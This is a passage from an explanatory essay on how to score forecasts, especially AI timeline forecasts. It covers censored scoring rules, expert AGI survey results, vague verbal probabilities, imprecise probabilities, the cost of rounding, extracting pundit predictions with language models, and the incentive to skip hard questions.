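| "Not before 2040" | January 2040 | Any day |
| "Within decades" | Any day | No agreed date |

Nobody can prove a forecast of "within decades" wrong after 20 years, because the forecaster can say they meant three decades, and after 30 years they can say four.

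The other two claims are specific, but when they settle depends on whether they are right. Every "by 2050" claim settled so far came true, because it can't fail until 2051, and every "not before 2040" claim settled so far failed, because it can't come true until 2040. Anyone who counts only settled claims will therefore conclude that the people who expected AI soon were always right and the skeptics always wrong, however good either group's forecasts were.

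One-sided claims are easier to grade when they state a confidence. "90% sure by 2040" means that the forecaster puts 90% of their probability on dates up to 2040. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes the quantile loss, the standard penalty for such bounds. For a 90% bound, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after the stated date and 0.1 for each year it comes before.

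Under quantile loss, if the event happens in 2030, "90% sure by 2040" loses 1 point and "90% sure by 2100" loses 7. If it happens in 2050, they lose 9 and 5. The penalty is 0.1 points for each year the event comes before the stated date and 0.9 for each year after, so a distant deadline reduces the penalty for a late arrival but increases it for an early one. For "90% sure it won't be before 2040", the two weights swap. A 90% range consists of two such bounds, at 5% and 95%, and their quantile losses add up to the interval score divided by 20.

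### Scoring a timeline that isn't finished

You can grade a timeline before the event happens, because after each year you know whether it happened that year, given that it hadn't happened before. For example, one forecaster might give the event a 25% chance each year and another 2%.

| | 25% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.0625 | 0.0004 |
| Log score if nothing happens | −0.42 bits | −0.03 bits |
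| Log score if it happens | −2.00 bits | −5.64 bits |

The 2% forecaster gains 0.39 bits on the 25% forecaster in a year without the event and loses 3.64 bits in a year with it. If both keep to their numbers, the 2% forecaster needs ten quiet years in a row to build a lead that would survive the event happening. That seems right, because the 25% forecaster also thought a quiet year was likely, at 75% compared with 98%. One such year is therefore weak evidence about who understands AI better, and critics who say each year that it refutes the optimists are claiming too much.

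"Nothing will happen this year" can also be a safe claim, which you can check by comparing the forecast with a baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance of happening this year, and it doesn't happen. The forecaster earns 0.12 bits of credit if the crowd said 10%, and none if the crowd also said 2%.

Under the log score, the yearly scores add up to the score for the whole timeline. The 25% forecaster gives the event a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 10.5%, chance of arriving in the fourth year, and the logarithm of that chance is the sum of the four yearly log scores. Until the event arrives, the running total is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave that it would not have happened by then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for medical studies that end before every patient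 has had the event.

The chance for each year has to take into account that the event didn't happen in earlier years. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over 2027 to 2036 gives 10% to 2027. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2035, the same forecast implies a 50% chance for 2035, and if it doesn't happen that year either, a 100% chance for 2036. A forecast that starts out cautious can become very confident if the forecaster never revises it.

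CRPS likewise sums the Brier scores only up to today. To score ranges, Taggart and colleagues replace every date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself, including the unknown date of the event. If the event hasn't happened by the cut-off, the two ranges from the first example score as follows.

| Cut-off | Range 2028–2034 | Range 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 3 |
| 2034 | 6 | 7 |
| 2037 | 66 | 10 |

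In 2037 the wide range has a much better provisional score, 10 against 66. But if the event came that year, the final scores would be 73 and 66. The provisional score counts only ten of the wide range's 73 years, so it understates the penalty for being vague about years that haven't come yet.

Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasters who predict them too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that broke down after six months on average. One forecaster made the best possible forecasts from the available information, while a pessimist with the same information systematically predicted breakdowns too early. Over the full set, the better forecaster had a CRPS of 0.495 against the pessimist's 0.576 (lower is better). But when the researchers stopped after four months and scored only the 21% of products that had broken down, the pessimist did better,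 with 0.237 against 0.315. The better forecaster was ahead again when they scored every product, broken or not, with a six-month cut-off.

A review of AI forecasts that covers only milestones already reached makes the same mistake. It favors people who expected everything soon, because it leaves out the unreached milestones that they predicted too early.

Even a correct interim ranking can reverse later. In the same simulation, one forecaster knew a lot but predicted breakdowns too late, and another knew less but was calibrated. The first forecaster was ahead with a six-month cut-off but behind with a twelve-month cut-off. A ranking of AI timelines made today could also reverse, because it covers only the years up to today.

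Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score computed before the event arrives can reliably reward an honest average date, because the average depends on the far future. Two people can give the same probability to every year up to 2040, and one can still have a much later average because they put 10% on the year 3000. Medians and ranges don't have this problem, so they are better to ask for.

### When only a YES can come early

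Metaculus's Moon landing question can resolve early only as YES. If the site stopped averaging forecasters' scores at a landing, it would reward them for starting with too high a probability, and this incentive can be large.

Suppose such a question is open for ten years and the event has a 5% chance of happening each year. An honest forecaster would start at 40%, the chance that it happens within the ten years. But the first year's forecast makes up the whole average if a YES comes in the first year, half of it if a YES comes in the second, and a tenth of it if the answer is NO. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 69% in the first year.

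With the fixed weights that Metaculus uses, each year counts for a tenth of the score whatever happens, so 40% is again the best forecast to report. But if a forecaster says 80% in the first year and the event happens at the end of that year, the 68 points they earned for that year add only 6.8 to their final score, and the other nine years score zero.

Medical statisticians made a similar mistake with a score called the survival-CRPS. It graded the whole forecast, including the years after the cut-off, for patients who had already had the event, but only the part up to the cut-off for other patients. The weight on later years therefore depended on the outcome, and this score also ranked the pessimist ahead in the simulation of broken products.

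Jonkers and colleagues deal with the harder problem of observation stopping at different times for different cases. Their scores correct for this with weights based on how likely observation was to continue. In their experiments, the scores sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one when the weights came from the forecast being evaluated, but not when the weights were fixed independently of it. The method assumes that, given what is known about each case, the time observation ends is unrelated to when the event would have happened. AI benchmarks could easily violate this assumption, for example if the people who run a test stop updating it because models are about to reach the top score.

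### The June 2026 expert timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

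- it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar in one respect. A panel votes on whether the milestone has been reached, so the result doesn't depend on an Atari game of the kind that has held up Metaculus's question, but the forecasts are then about when the panel will agree that it has been reached.

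The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so it would be misleading to report them as "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive this century gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If we draw a straight line between the last two points, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. These figures are medians across a panel, so there may be no panelist who holds exactly this view.

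The experts' 50% range is 2039 to 2065, and its interval score is the width plus four times the miss, both in years. The range scores 26 if the panel agrees in 2050 and 62 if it agrees in 2030. A 50% range of 2029 to 2033 would score 72 in the first case and 4 in the second. An early miss of the experts' range could happen at any time before 2039, but a late miss can't happen until 2066. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, the range never gets a score, and only the 80% does.

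A 20% chance by the end of 2039, spread evenly, is about 1.6% a year, so the experts are in nearly the same position as the 2% forecaster. They would lose 0.02 bits if 2027 passed without agreement that AGI had arrived, and almost six bits if people agreed that it had arrived that year.

Another question in the survey can be checked much sooner. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. A record can't fall, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. The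 median forecasts for when the record would reach eight hours were 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public, so that question will show which group was most accurate long before the AGI question does.

### What Carlini's ranges could show in advance

Respondents to Carlini's questionnaire each gave about 15 ranges at 90% confidence. They were due to get their first results in January 2026, but some properties of their answers could be measured immediately.

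Sharpness depends only on the forecast. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) starts by counting the answers a forecast rules out. If a forecast leaves k of n possible answers open, its sharpness is (n − k)/(n − 1). Among the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, a forecast of "2028–2034" leaves seven open and gets 0.92, while "2027–2100" gets 0. Syrjänen extends the measure to probabilities but deliberately ignores which answers they are assigned to, so a forecast split evenly between 2030 and 2031 is as sharp as one split evenly between 2030 and 2090. For dates, the width of the range is usually more informative.

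We can also detect a group's overconfidence before any answer is known. Suppose ten people give 90% ranges for the same quantity, and five say 10 to 20 while the other five say 30 to 50. No answer lies in more than five of the ranges, so at least half of these people will miss. For each question, we can find the value that falls inside the most ranges and calculate the share of ranges that contain it. If that share averages less than 90% over all the questions, the group's ranges are too narrow whatever the answers turn out to be. An average of 90% or more wouldn't prove that the group was calibrated, because the answers could still fall outside most of the ranges.

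Fifteen ranges are too few to show much about one respondent's calibration, even after the answers are known. Someone whose 90% ranges are well calibrated should expect one or two misses and, if the questions were independent, would have a 21% chance of no misses and a 6% chance of four or more. But questions about AI progress aren't independent, and a year of unexpectedly fast progress could push many answers above the top of people's ranges at once. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) advises against formal tests of calibration in most practical settings for this reason.

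## What to do with a claim that has no number or date

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which jolted his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the board's disagreement about the odds shook him more than his questioner's misunderstanding, because the board had all agreed to the same words.

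Ten years later the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated about a 30% chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion by Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro. In writing they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favorable. The invasion went ahead and failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the episode.

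Kent's remedy was a chart that gave five phrases fixed meanings, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6) through "probable" (75%, give or take 12) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, refused to go along. They liked phrases such as "may well" because these hint at odds when the evidence wouldn't support "probably". The chart also had gaps, so a probability of 15%, for example, falls between two of its categories.

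In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents chose odds within ten points of the most common answer.

| Phrase | Analysts' most common reading | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
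| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

People interpreted "serious possibility" as anything from about 25% to 95%, with answers clustering around two separate values. They agreed well on ordinary words like "probably", so some verbal estimates are less vague than others. The policy officers, who had to act on the reports, consistently assigned the phrases lower odds than the analysts did.

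More recent studies have found the same spread, and some of it comes from the subject matter. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. When an event could kill someone, a 10% chance may seem high enough to call "likely". People who call an AI catastrophe "likely" could be using the word the same way. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review covering 145 terms, found that "rare" meant a 10% risk on average.

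Official glossaries don't settle what a word like "likely" means, because they disagree. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers often ignore such glossaries anyway. "Possible" is especially ambiguous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies in which people split into two groups, one reading it as near zero and the other as near 50%.

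### A panel to translate the pundits

In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed scoring prominent commentators whether or not they gave numbers. Under the procedure he describes in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, a politically balanced panel of readers would study a pundit's text and estimate the probability the pundit most plausibly meant. If the panel's readings covered a range, such as 20–80% for "distinct possibility", the organizers would use the middle. They would publish the estimate and invite the pundit to correct it. Superforecasters would answer the same question, and the outcome would show who had done better.

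His worked example was a sentence by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary: "The risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets." The panel read this as a probability of 70–99%, centering on 85%, and the superforecasters said 72%. With the superforecasters as the baseline, Summers's credit in bits would depend on the reading as follows.

| Reading of Summers | Credit if he was right | Credit if he was wrong |
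|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| 85% | +0.24 | −0.90 |
| 99% | +0.46 | −4.81 |

If Summers could decide afterward what probability he had meant, he could claim to have beaten the superforecasters whatever happened to inflation. He would say he had meant 99% if he was right and 70% if he was wrong. Fixing the probability at 85% beforehand prevents that, but his prediction still can't be checked because he gave no date and didn't list the countries. A panel would have to supply those too, and readers could disagree about them as much as about the probability.

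In March 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock $500,000 to spend on this plan or his other forecasting work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* mentions worries that Tetlock had little time for the project and that nobody involved had much experience running a large public one. The staff estimated a 50% chance that the project "or something like it" would translate at least five more pundit predictions by the end of 2016. The match doesn't seem to have produced a public scorecard.

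### The value of staying vague

Suppose a pundit calls an event a "distinct possibility", which readers could take as 20% or 80%. The pundit can later claim to have meant 80% if the event happens and 20% if it doesn't, for a log score of log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 bits, either way. Someone who said 50% gets −1 bit either way, so the vague phrase gains the pundit 0.68 bits. To average −0.32 bits without reinterpreting their forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would have to know enough to say about 94% or 6% on every question.

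An evaluator can take away this advantage in at least four ways.

| Convention | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None: the pundit picks the reading afterwards | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| The panel's midpoint (50%) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The least favorable reading | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| The baseline's probability | Same as the baseline | Same as the baseline |
| Exclusion | No score | No score |

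Using the midpoint gives the pundit the same score as saying 50%. A pundit who believes 80% would expect a score of −0.72 bits from saying so and −1 bit from the vague phrase, so anyone with a definite opinion has a reason to state it. A pundit who believes 50% expects the same score either way, and can still alarm an audience with a vague phrase that is scored as 50%. The midpoint also works badly when readers split into two groups. If half read "possible" as 0% and half as 50%, the midpoint is 25%, which none of them thought the speaker meant.

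Under the least favorable reading, the pundit is scored as if they had said 20% when the event happens and 80% when it doesn't. Any single number from 20% to 80% would have scored at least as well in both cases, so a pundit who plans to make a prediction has no reason to be vague. But the penalty depends on how far-fetched a reading the evaluator will accept. If a critic insists that "could" might mean 1%, the pundit can lose 6.6 bits for a correct prediction. Pundits who never agreed to this rule would be right to complain, and those who knew about it might well stop making predictions instead of adding numbers to them.

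If the claim is given the baseline's probability, it neither earns nor loses credit. Forecasters who disagree with the baseline expect to gain by stating their own probability, because the credit is a proper score, and those with nothing to add can stay vague without penalty. This is roughly what an evaluator should want, but it lets a risk-averse pundit stay vague forever.

Excluding vague claims gives the same total credit as scoring them at the baseline, where they earn zero bits, but it changes the average. Suppose a forecaster makes 10 precise claims that earn 0.5 bits each and 90 vague ones. The average is 0.5 bits if the vague claims are excluded and 0.05 if they are scored at the baseline. Exclusion therefore encourages forecasters to give numbers only where they expect to score well.

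For pundits who never agreed to take part, the baseline convention looks like the fairest default, provided the scorecard also shows how many of their claims were vague. The midpoint is better if the pundit accepted the panel's reading before the outcome was known, because the pundit has then agreed to the number. The least favorable reading suits contests whose entrants know the rule when they join.

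An evaluator with a long enough record of a pundit's claims could do without a panel. If 60% of the things a pundit called "likely" have happened, the evaluator can read that pundit's "likely" as 60%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did something similar for language models. They first assigned each of 115 phrases the probability that people attach to it, and used these numbers to predict which of a model's answers were correct. For GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems, the predictions were worse than chance. They then fitted new numbers to the models' own record of right and wrong answers. Fitting numbers to pundits' records in this way would make every pundit calibrated by construction, so pundits could earn credit only for discrimination, by using stronger words for things that happened than for things that didn't.

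### When the date is missing

Time words are as vague as probability words. When Wark asked analysts what "next few years" meant, 19% chose two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Predictions about AI often use "soon", which must be even vaguer.

An evaluator who supplies a date should also adjust the baseline to match. Suppose a pundit is 80% sure that an event will happen "soon", and the crowd gives it a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033.

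| When the event happens | Credit if "soon" means by 2028 | Credit if "soon" means by 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | +2.00 bits | +0.68 bits |
| 2031 | −2.00 bits | +0.68 bits |
| After 2033 | −2.00 bits | −1.32 bits |

The later deadline makes the claim more likely to come true, and the higher baseline reduces the credit for it. A pundit who asks for more time can have it, but scores 1.32 bits lower if the event comes early. The pundit has to choose the deadline before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise they would choose the first column if the event happened in 2028 and the second column if it didn't.

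A claim that lacks several details is harder to score because the possible readings multiply. To score "AI may soon replace most programmers", a panel would have to supply a probability, a date and a definition of "replace". If each has two plausible readings, the claim could mean any of eight forecasts, and the pundit can wait to see which does best before choosing one.

### Meehl's credit for risk

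The psychologist Paul Meehl worked on a related problem in science. Many theories in psychology predicted only that some difference would not be zero, which is nearly always true, so passing the test was no great achievement. In 1990 he proposed an index that credits a theory for the risk it ran and needs no stated probability:

index = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

S is the width of the range of possible results, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is the distance from the allowed range to the actual result, or zero if the result falls inside it. The first factor measures closeness, and the second measures how much the theory ruled out. If every possible result counts equally, the second factor is the same as Bar-Hillel and Carnap's cont.

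Take predictions of an exam score that could be anything from 0 to 100, and turns out to be 60.

| Prediction | Closeness | Share ruled out | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 20–100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0–100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow range gets by far the best score even though it misses the correct answer. Most people would agree with that ranking, as they did with the ranking of answers about the number of United Nations members.

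The index fails as a way to reward forecasters, though, because their best strategy is always to name a single value. Someone who thinks all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely expects an index of 0.72 from predicting "45–55" and 0.75 from predicting "50". A scientist has less room to exploit this than a pundit, who can pick any range, because the assumptions of the scientist's theory determine the range.

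The index also depends on S. If everyone already knew that the score would be between 40 and 70, S should be 30, and the prediction of 45–55 would get 0.56 instead of 0.86. Choosing S raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline. Still, when a pundit gives a range without a confidence level, the index is a reasonable quick check on whether the claim ruled anything out.

### Is a single number too precise?

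Some philosophers and statisticians disagree with these conventions, which all treat a wide range of probabilities as a defect. A forecaster with little evidence may have no reason to prefer 50% to 40% or 60%, so an honest forecast would be a range, which specialists call an imprecise probability. On this view, "somewhere between 20% and 80%" may correctly describe the evidence about human-level AI by 2040, and a rule that demands one number forces the forecaster to make one up.

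No ordinary scoring rule can get forecasters to report a range like "20–80%" when they believe the range and a single number when they believe the number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves this in general, and the log score shows why. Someone who believes 20% or 80% and says so expects −0.72 bits, while someone who believes 50% and says so expects −1. Now add a score for the report "20–80%", with one value after a YES and another after a NO. If forecasters who think the right probability could be anywhere in that range are to report it, the range must do at least as well as any single number, wherever in the range the right probability is. Its expected score must therefore be at least −0.72 at both 20% and 80%. That expected score is a straight line in the probability, so it is at least −0.72 at 50% too. People who firmly believe 50% would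 then also report "20–80%", because they would expect at least −0.72 instead of −1.

A scoring rule generous enough for honestly vague forecasters also rewards everyone else for being vague. Singh and colleagues show that the only rules without this defect give every forecast the same score, which makes them useless. Earlier authors reached similar conclusions, and some warned that compromises can reward false precision.

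Singh and colleagues get around the result by including the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker needs a way to turn a range into an action, such as averaging the probabilities in it or preparing for the worst of them. If the decision-maker announces the method in advance and pays the forecaster a share of the benefits, the forecaster has no reason to lie, but also no particular reason to report the range. If the method is averaging, for example, "50%" leads to the same action as "20–80%".

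The last step is to randomize the method. The decision-maker announces only that, after seeing the forecast, they will draw a random weight and use it to average the two ends of the range. If the draw gives three quarters of the weight to the upper end, "20–80%" becomes 65%. The forecaster is assumed to judge their own prospects with the same weight, so they want the report to come out at 65% in that case and at 50% if the weights are equal. Reporting their true range is the only way to get the number they want for every possible draw.

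The argument depends heavily on that assumption. The draw is independent of whether the event happens. If every weight is equally likely and forecasts are graded with the log score, "20–80%" averages −1.10 bits over the possible draws, whether the outcome is YES or NO, while "50%" gets −1 in both cases. A forecaster who cares only about the average score would therefore still say 50%. The method also needs the forecaster's cooperation from the start, so nobody could apply it to a pundit's old articles.

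Lewis's simpler answer, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, is to state a precise number and add how easily it would change. In Lewis's example, someone might give 50% both to a coin toss and to whether it is before noon in a place they have never heard of. The coin toss will stay at 50%, while a few seconds of searching will move the other number to nearly 0% or 100%. Someone forecasting a famine could say "12%, but with five more hours of work I'd expect to move by six points". The 12% gets an ordinary score, and the forecaster can check the expected six-point change by doing the work.

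Defenders of ranges can reply that some people have no best guess to report. Kent thought so too, so he reserved "possible" for events without odds. But someone who has to decide today whether to fund famine relief will act as if the chance were above or below some threshold, and Lewis argues that they should then use their best unrounded estimate, however shaky. A major advantage of his proposal for scoring is that it works with existing rules.

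### The cost of rounding

If people can't tell 60% from 65%, using words instead of numbers loses nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested whether people can make such distinctions, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament with 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. They divided the probability scale into a few bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

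Each number of bins corresponds to a way of expressing uncertainty. Phrases like "we judge that" imply only that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and American intelligence guidelines use seven.

| Average increase in Brier score (higher is worse) | 7 bins (2015 guidelines) | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
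| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

Most people's forecasts lose very little accuracy when seven well-chosen phrases replace the numbers, but they lose a lot when reduced to a flat "it will" or "it won't". The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to zero. If someone says 1% about an event that doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the middle of the lower of two bins, raises the score to 0.0625. But superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale, including about 2% near even odds.

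Rounding sometimes helped the others. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, forecasters as a whole scored better after Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts into seven bins, presumably because many forecasters had been overconfident.

These figures understate how much is lost by using words instead of numbers, because they were calculated as if every reader knew exactly which bin a phrase belongs to. Kent's colleagues couldn't agree on that among themselves. But the figures may overstate the loss for AI forecasts made ten years ahead. The average forecast in the data came 76 days before its question closed, and forecasters looking ten years ahead probably know less, so rounding their forecasts may discard less information.

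Lewis also discusses a finding that rounding forecasts to the nearest 10% did statistically significant harm only to superforecasters' accuracy. He thinks ordinary forecasters lose some accuracy too, but too little for the test to detect. This seems likely, since rounding an informative forecast should generally remove a bit of its information. For grading pundits, getting any number at all matters far more than the difference between 60% and 65%.

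### Extracting predictions with language models

Tetlock's panels needed people to read everything a pundit wrote. Language models can now do the reading, and several people have tried it. In 2022 the research firm Arb spent about eight person-weeks collecting and grading predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to OpenAI's o1 model. Arb had found 14 predictions in it. The model found 15, 10 of which matched Arb's, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade. An older model, GPT-4o, found 6 predictions in one run and 17 in another. The post *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, from January 2025, asked readers whose predictions to grade next.

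Spicer then tried a scenario for 2022 to 2026 that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had written in 2021. According to *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a human reader found 33 predictions, while the model o3-mini found 29, of which 23 were valid. The human had missed two of the valid ones. Most of the model's mistakes changed what the author had committed to. It merged separate claims about a system's size, training time and cost into one, so that an error in any of them would make the whole prediction wrong. It also turned a remark that China's leaders would privately move up their plans for Taiwan into a prediction with a deadline of 2030, a year that Kokotajlo hadn't given, and later graded that prediction five years before the deadline.

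The invented deadline was partly a result of the instructions. The prompt, which Spicer posted on GitHub as jonnyspicer, instructs the model to use its "best judgment" to assign a year when the author gives none, and to leave out predictions that are too vague. The model is therefore the only judge of missing dates, and there is no count of the predictions it leaves out, so a reader of the results can't tell how vague the original was.

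Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for predictions like these, which have no probabilities, and follows Arb in multiplying a grade for correctness (0 to 2) by a grade for difficulty (1 to 5). Difficulty is 1 for what everybody already knew and 5 for a prediction with no trend behind it. Like Meehl's index, this gives little credit to safe claims. But a wrong prediction scores zero however wild it was, so forecasters lose nothing by guessing wildly. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of being right scores 2.5 points on average, while a certain claim of difficulty 1 scores 2.

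Models could also replace Tetlock's readers in turning words into probabilities. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to do this for 11 expressions, and the models ranked them in the same order as people do. The models gave somewhat higher probabilities than people for most expressions, and a much higher one for "possible" (51% against 37%). Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent but increased the disagreement between models, so a panel should include several models.

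Old predictions carry a more serious risk, because the model's training data may include the outcome. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and others that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it is attached to a statement they rate as true, and that this bias is much larger than in people. A model trained on data that includes the outcome might therefore read a pundit's "likely" as 85% for an event that happened and 65% for one that didn't. The pundit would benefit much as if they had chosen the reading themselves after the event. Replacing the event with a neutral placeholder in the model's input would reduce the bias, but it would also remove context that a human panel would use.

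Matching each prediction to an existing market avoids some of these problems, because the market has resolution criteria, a deadline and a baseline. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026) did this for 33 predictions from podcasts, using prices on Kalshi. By late May, 15 had resolved, and the speakers had been right about 10 of them (67%). Across all 33, however, prices had moved against the speakers by an average of 4.9 cents on the dollar since the episodes came out, so anyone who had bet on the predictions at the market price back then would have been losing money on average.

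## Which questions are asked and which forecasts are counted

Two thirds of the podcast predictions that had resolved by late May came true, but the speakers chose what to predict and could have favored easy questions. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest on every question they answer, but it doesn't encourage them to answer hard ones or affect which forecasts people later remember.

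### Skipping the hard questions

Forecasters can improve their average Brier score by skipping many questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. Someone who correctly reports a probability of q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is worse than p(1 − p) whenever q is closer to 50% than p is.

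Forecaster B, who said 80% on 30 questions and about 8.6% on the other 70, had an average penalty of 0.103. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is above 0.103 when p is between about 12% and 88%. B's 80% forecasts therefore made the average worse, although they were calibrated and informative. A forecast between 33% and 67% would have made it worse whatever the outcome, because its penalty is always above 0.103.

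Subtracting the crowd's score on each question changes which questions are worth skipping. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the answer is NO, forecasting 0% improves on the crowd's score by only a few thousandths. Good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, according to Sempere and Lawsen, so even this perfect forecast would lower a good forecaster's average.

The table shows what B would gain by choosing which questions to answer if the crowd had forecast 30% on all 100 questions. The last column uses the crowd's forecast for any question B skipped, so a skipped question adds zero.

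| What B answers | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average gain over the crowd, answered questions only | Average gain over the crowd, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Only the 70 at 8.6% | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Only the 30 at 80% | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.075 |

B gets its best plain average by giving only the 8.6% forecasts. It gets its best average gain on answered questions by giving only the 80% forecasts, which were furthest from the crowd's. B has a reason to answer every question only when the set of questions is fixed and the baseline forecast is used for any that B skips.

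Adding scores up instead of averaging them also removes the reason to skip questions, because even a tiny expected gain raises the total. But forecasters can then build high totals by answering many questions, as people who copied the crowd could on Metaculus. One of the site's top 50 forecasters judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. At least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community's forecast. Scoring each forecast relative to the crowd's before adding up the scores avoids this, since copying the crowd earns zero.

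Scores also depend on how an evaluator fills in missing forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gave a forecasting system that didn't answer a question the score for equal odds, and gave a person who joined a question late the median forecaster's score for the days they had missed. The equal-odds rule encourages guessing, because a forecaster who doesn't answer loses ground whenever the crowd is informed. The median rule helps weak forecasters, who would probably have done worse if they had answered on the first day. Filling in the crowd's forecast from those days neither rewards nor penalizes a missing answer, although a reader would still want to see the forecaster's coverage next to the score.

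Scoring is simpler when every forecaster must answer every question. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) compares such a tournament to golf, where all the players face the same course. Part of the expected Brier score depends only on the true probabilities. That part is the same for all contestants, so it cancels when we subtract one contestant's total from another's. With enough questions, the difference shows whose forecasts were closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody ever learns what those were.

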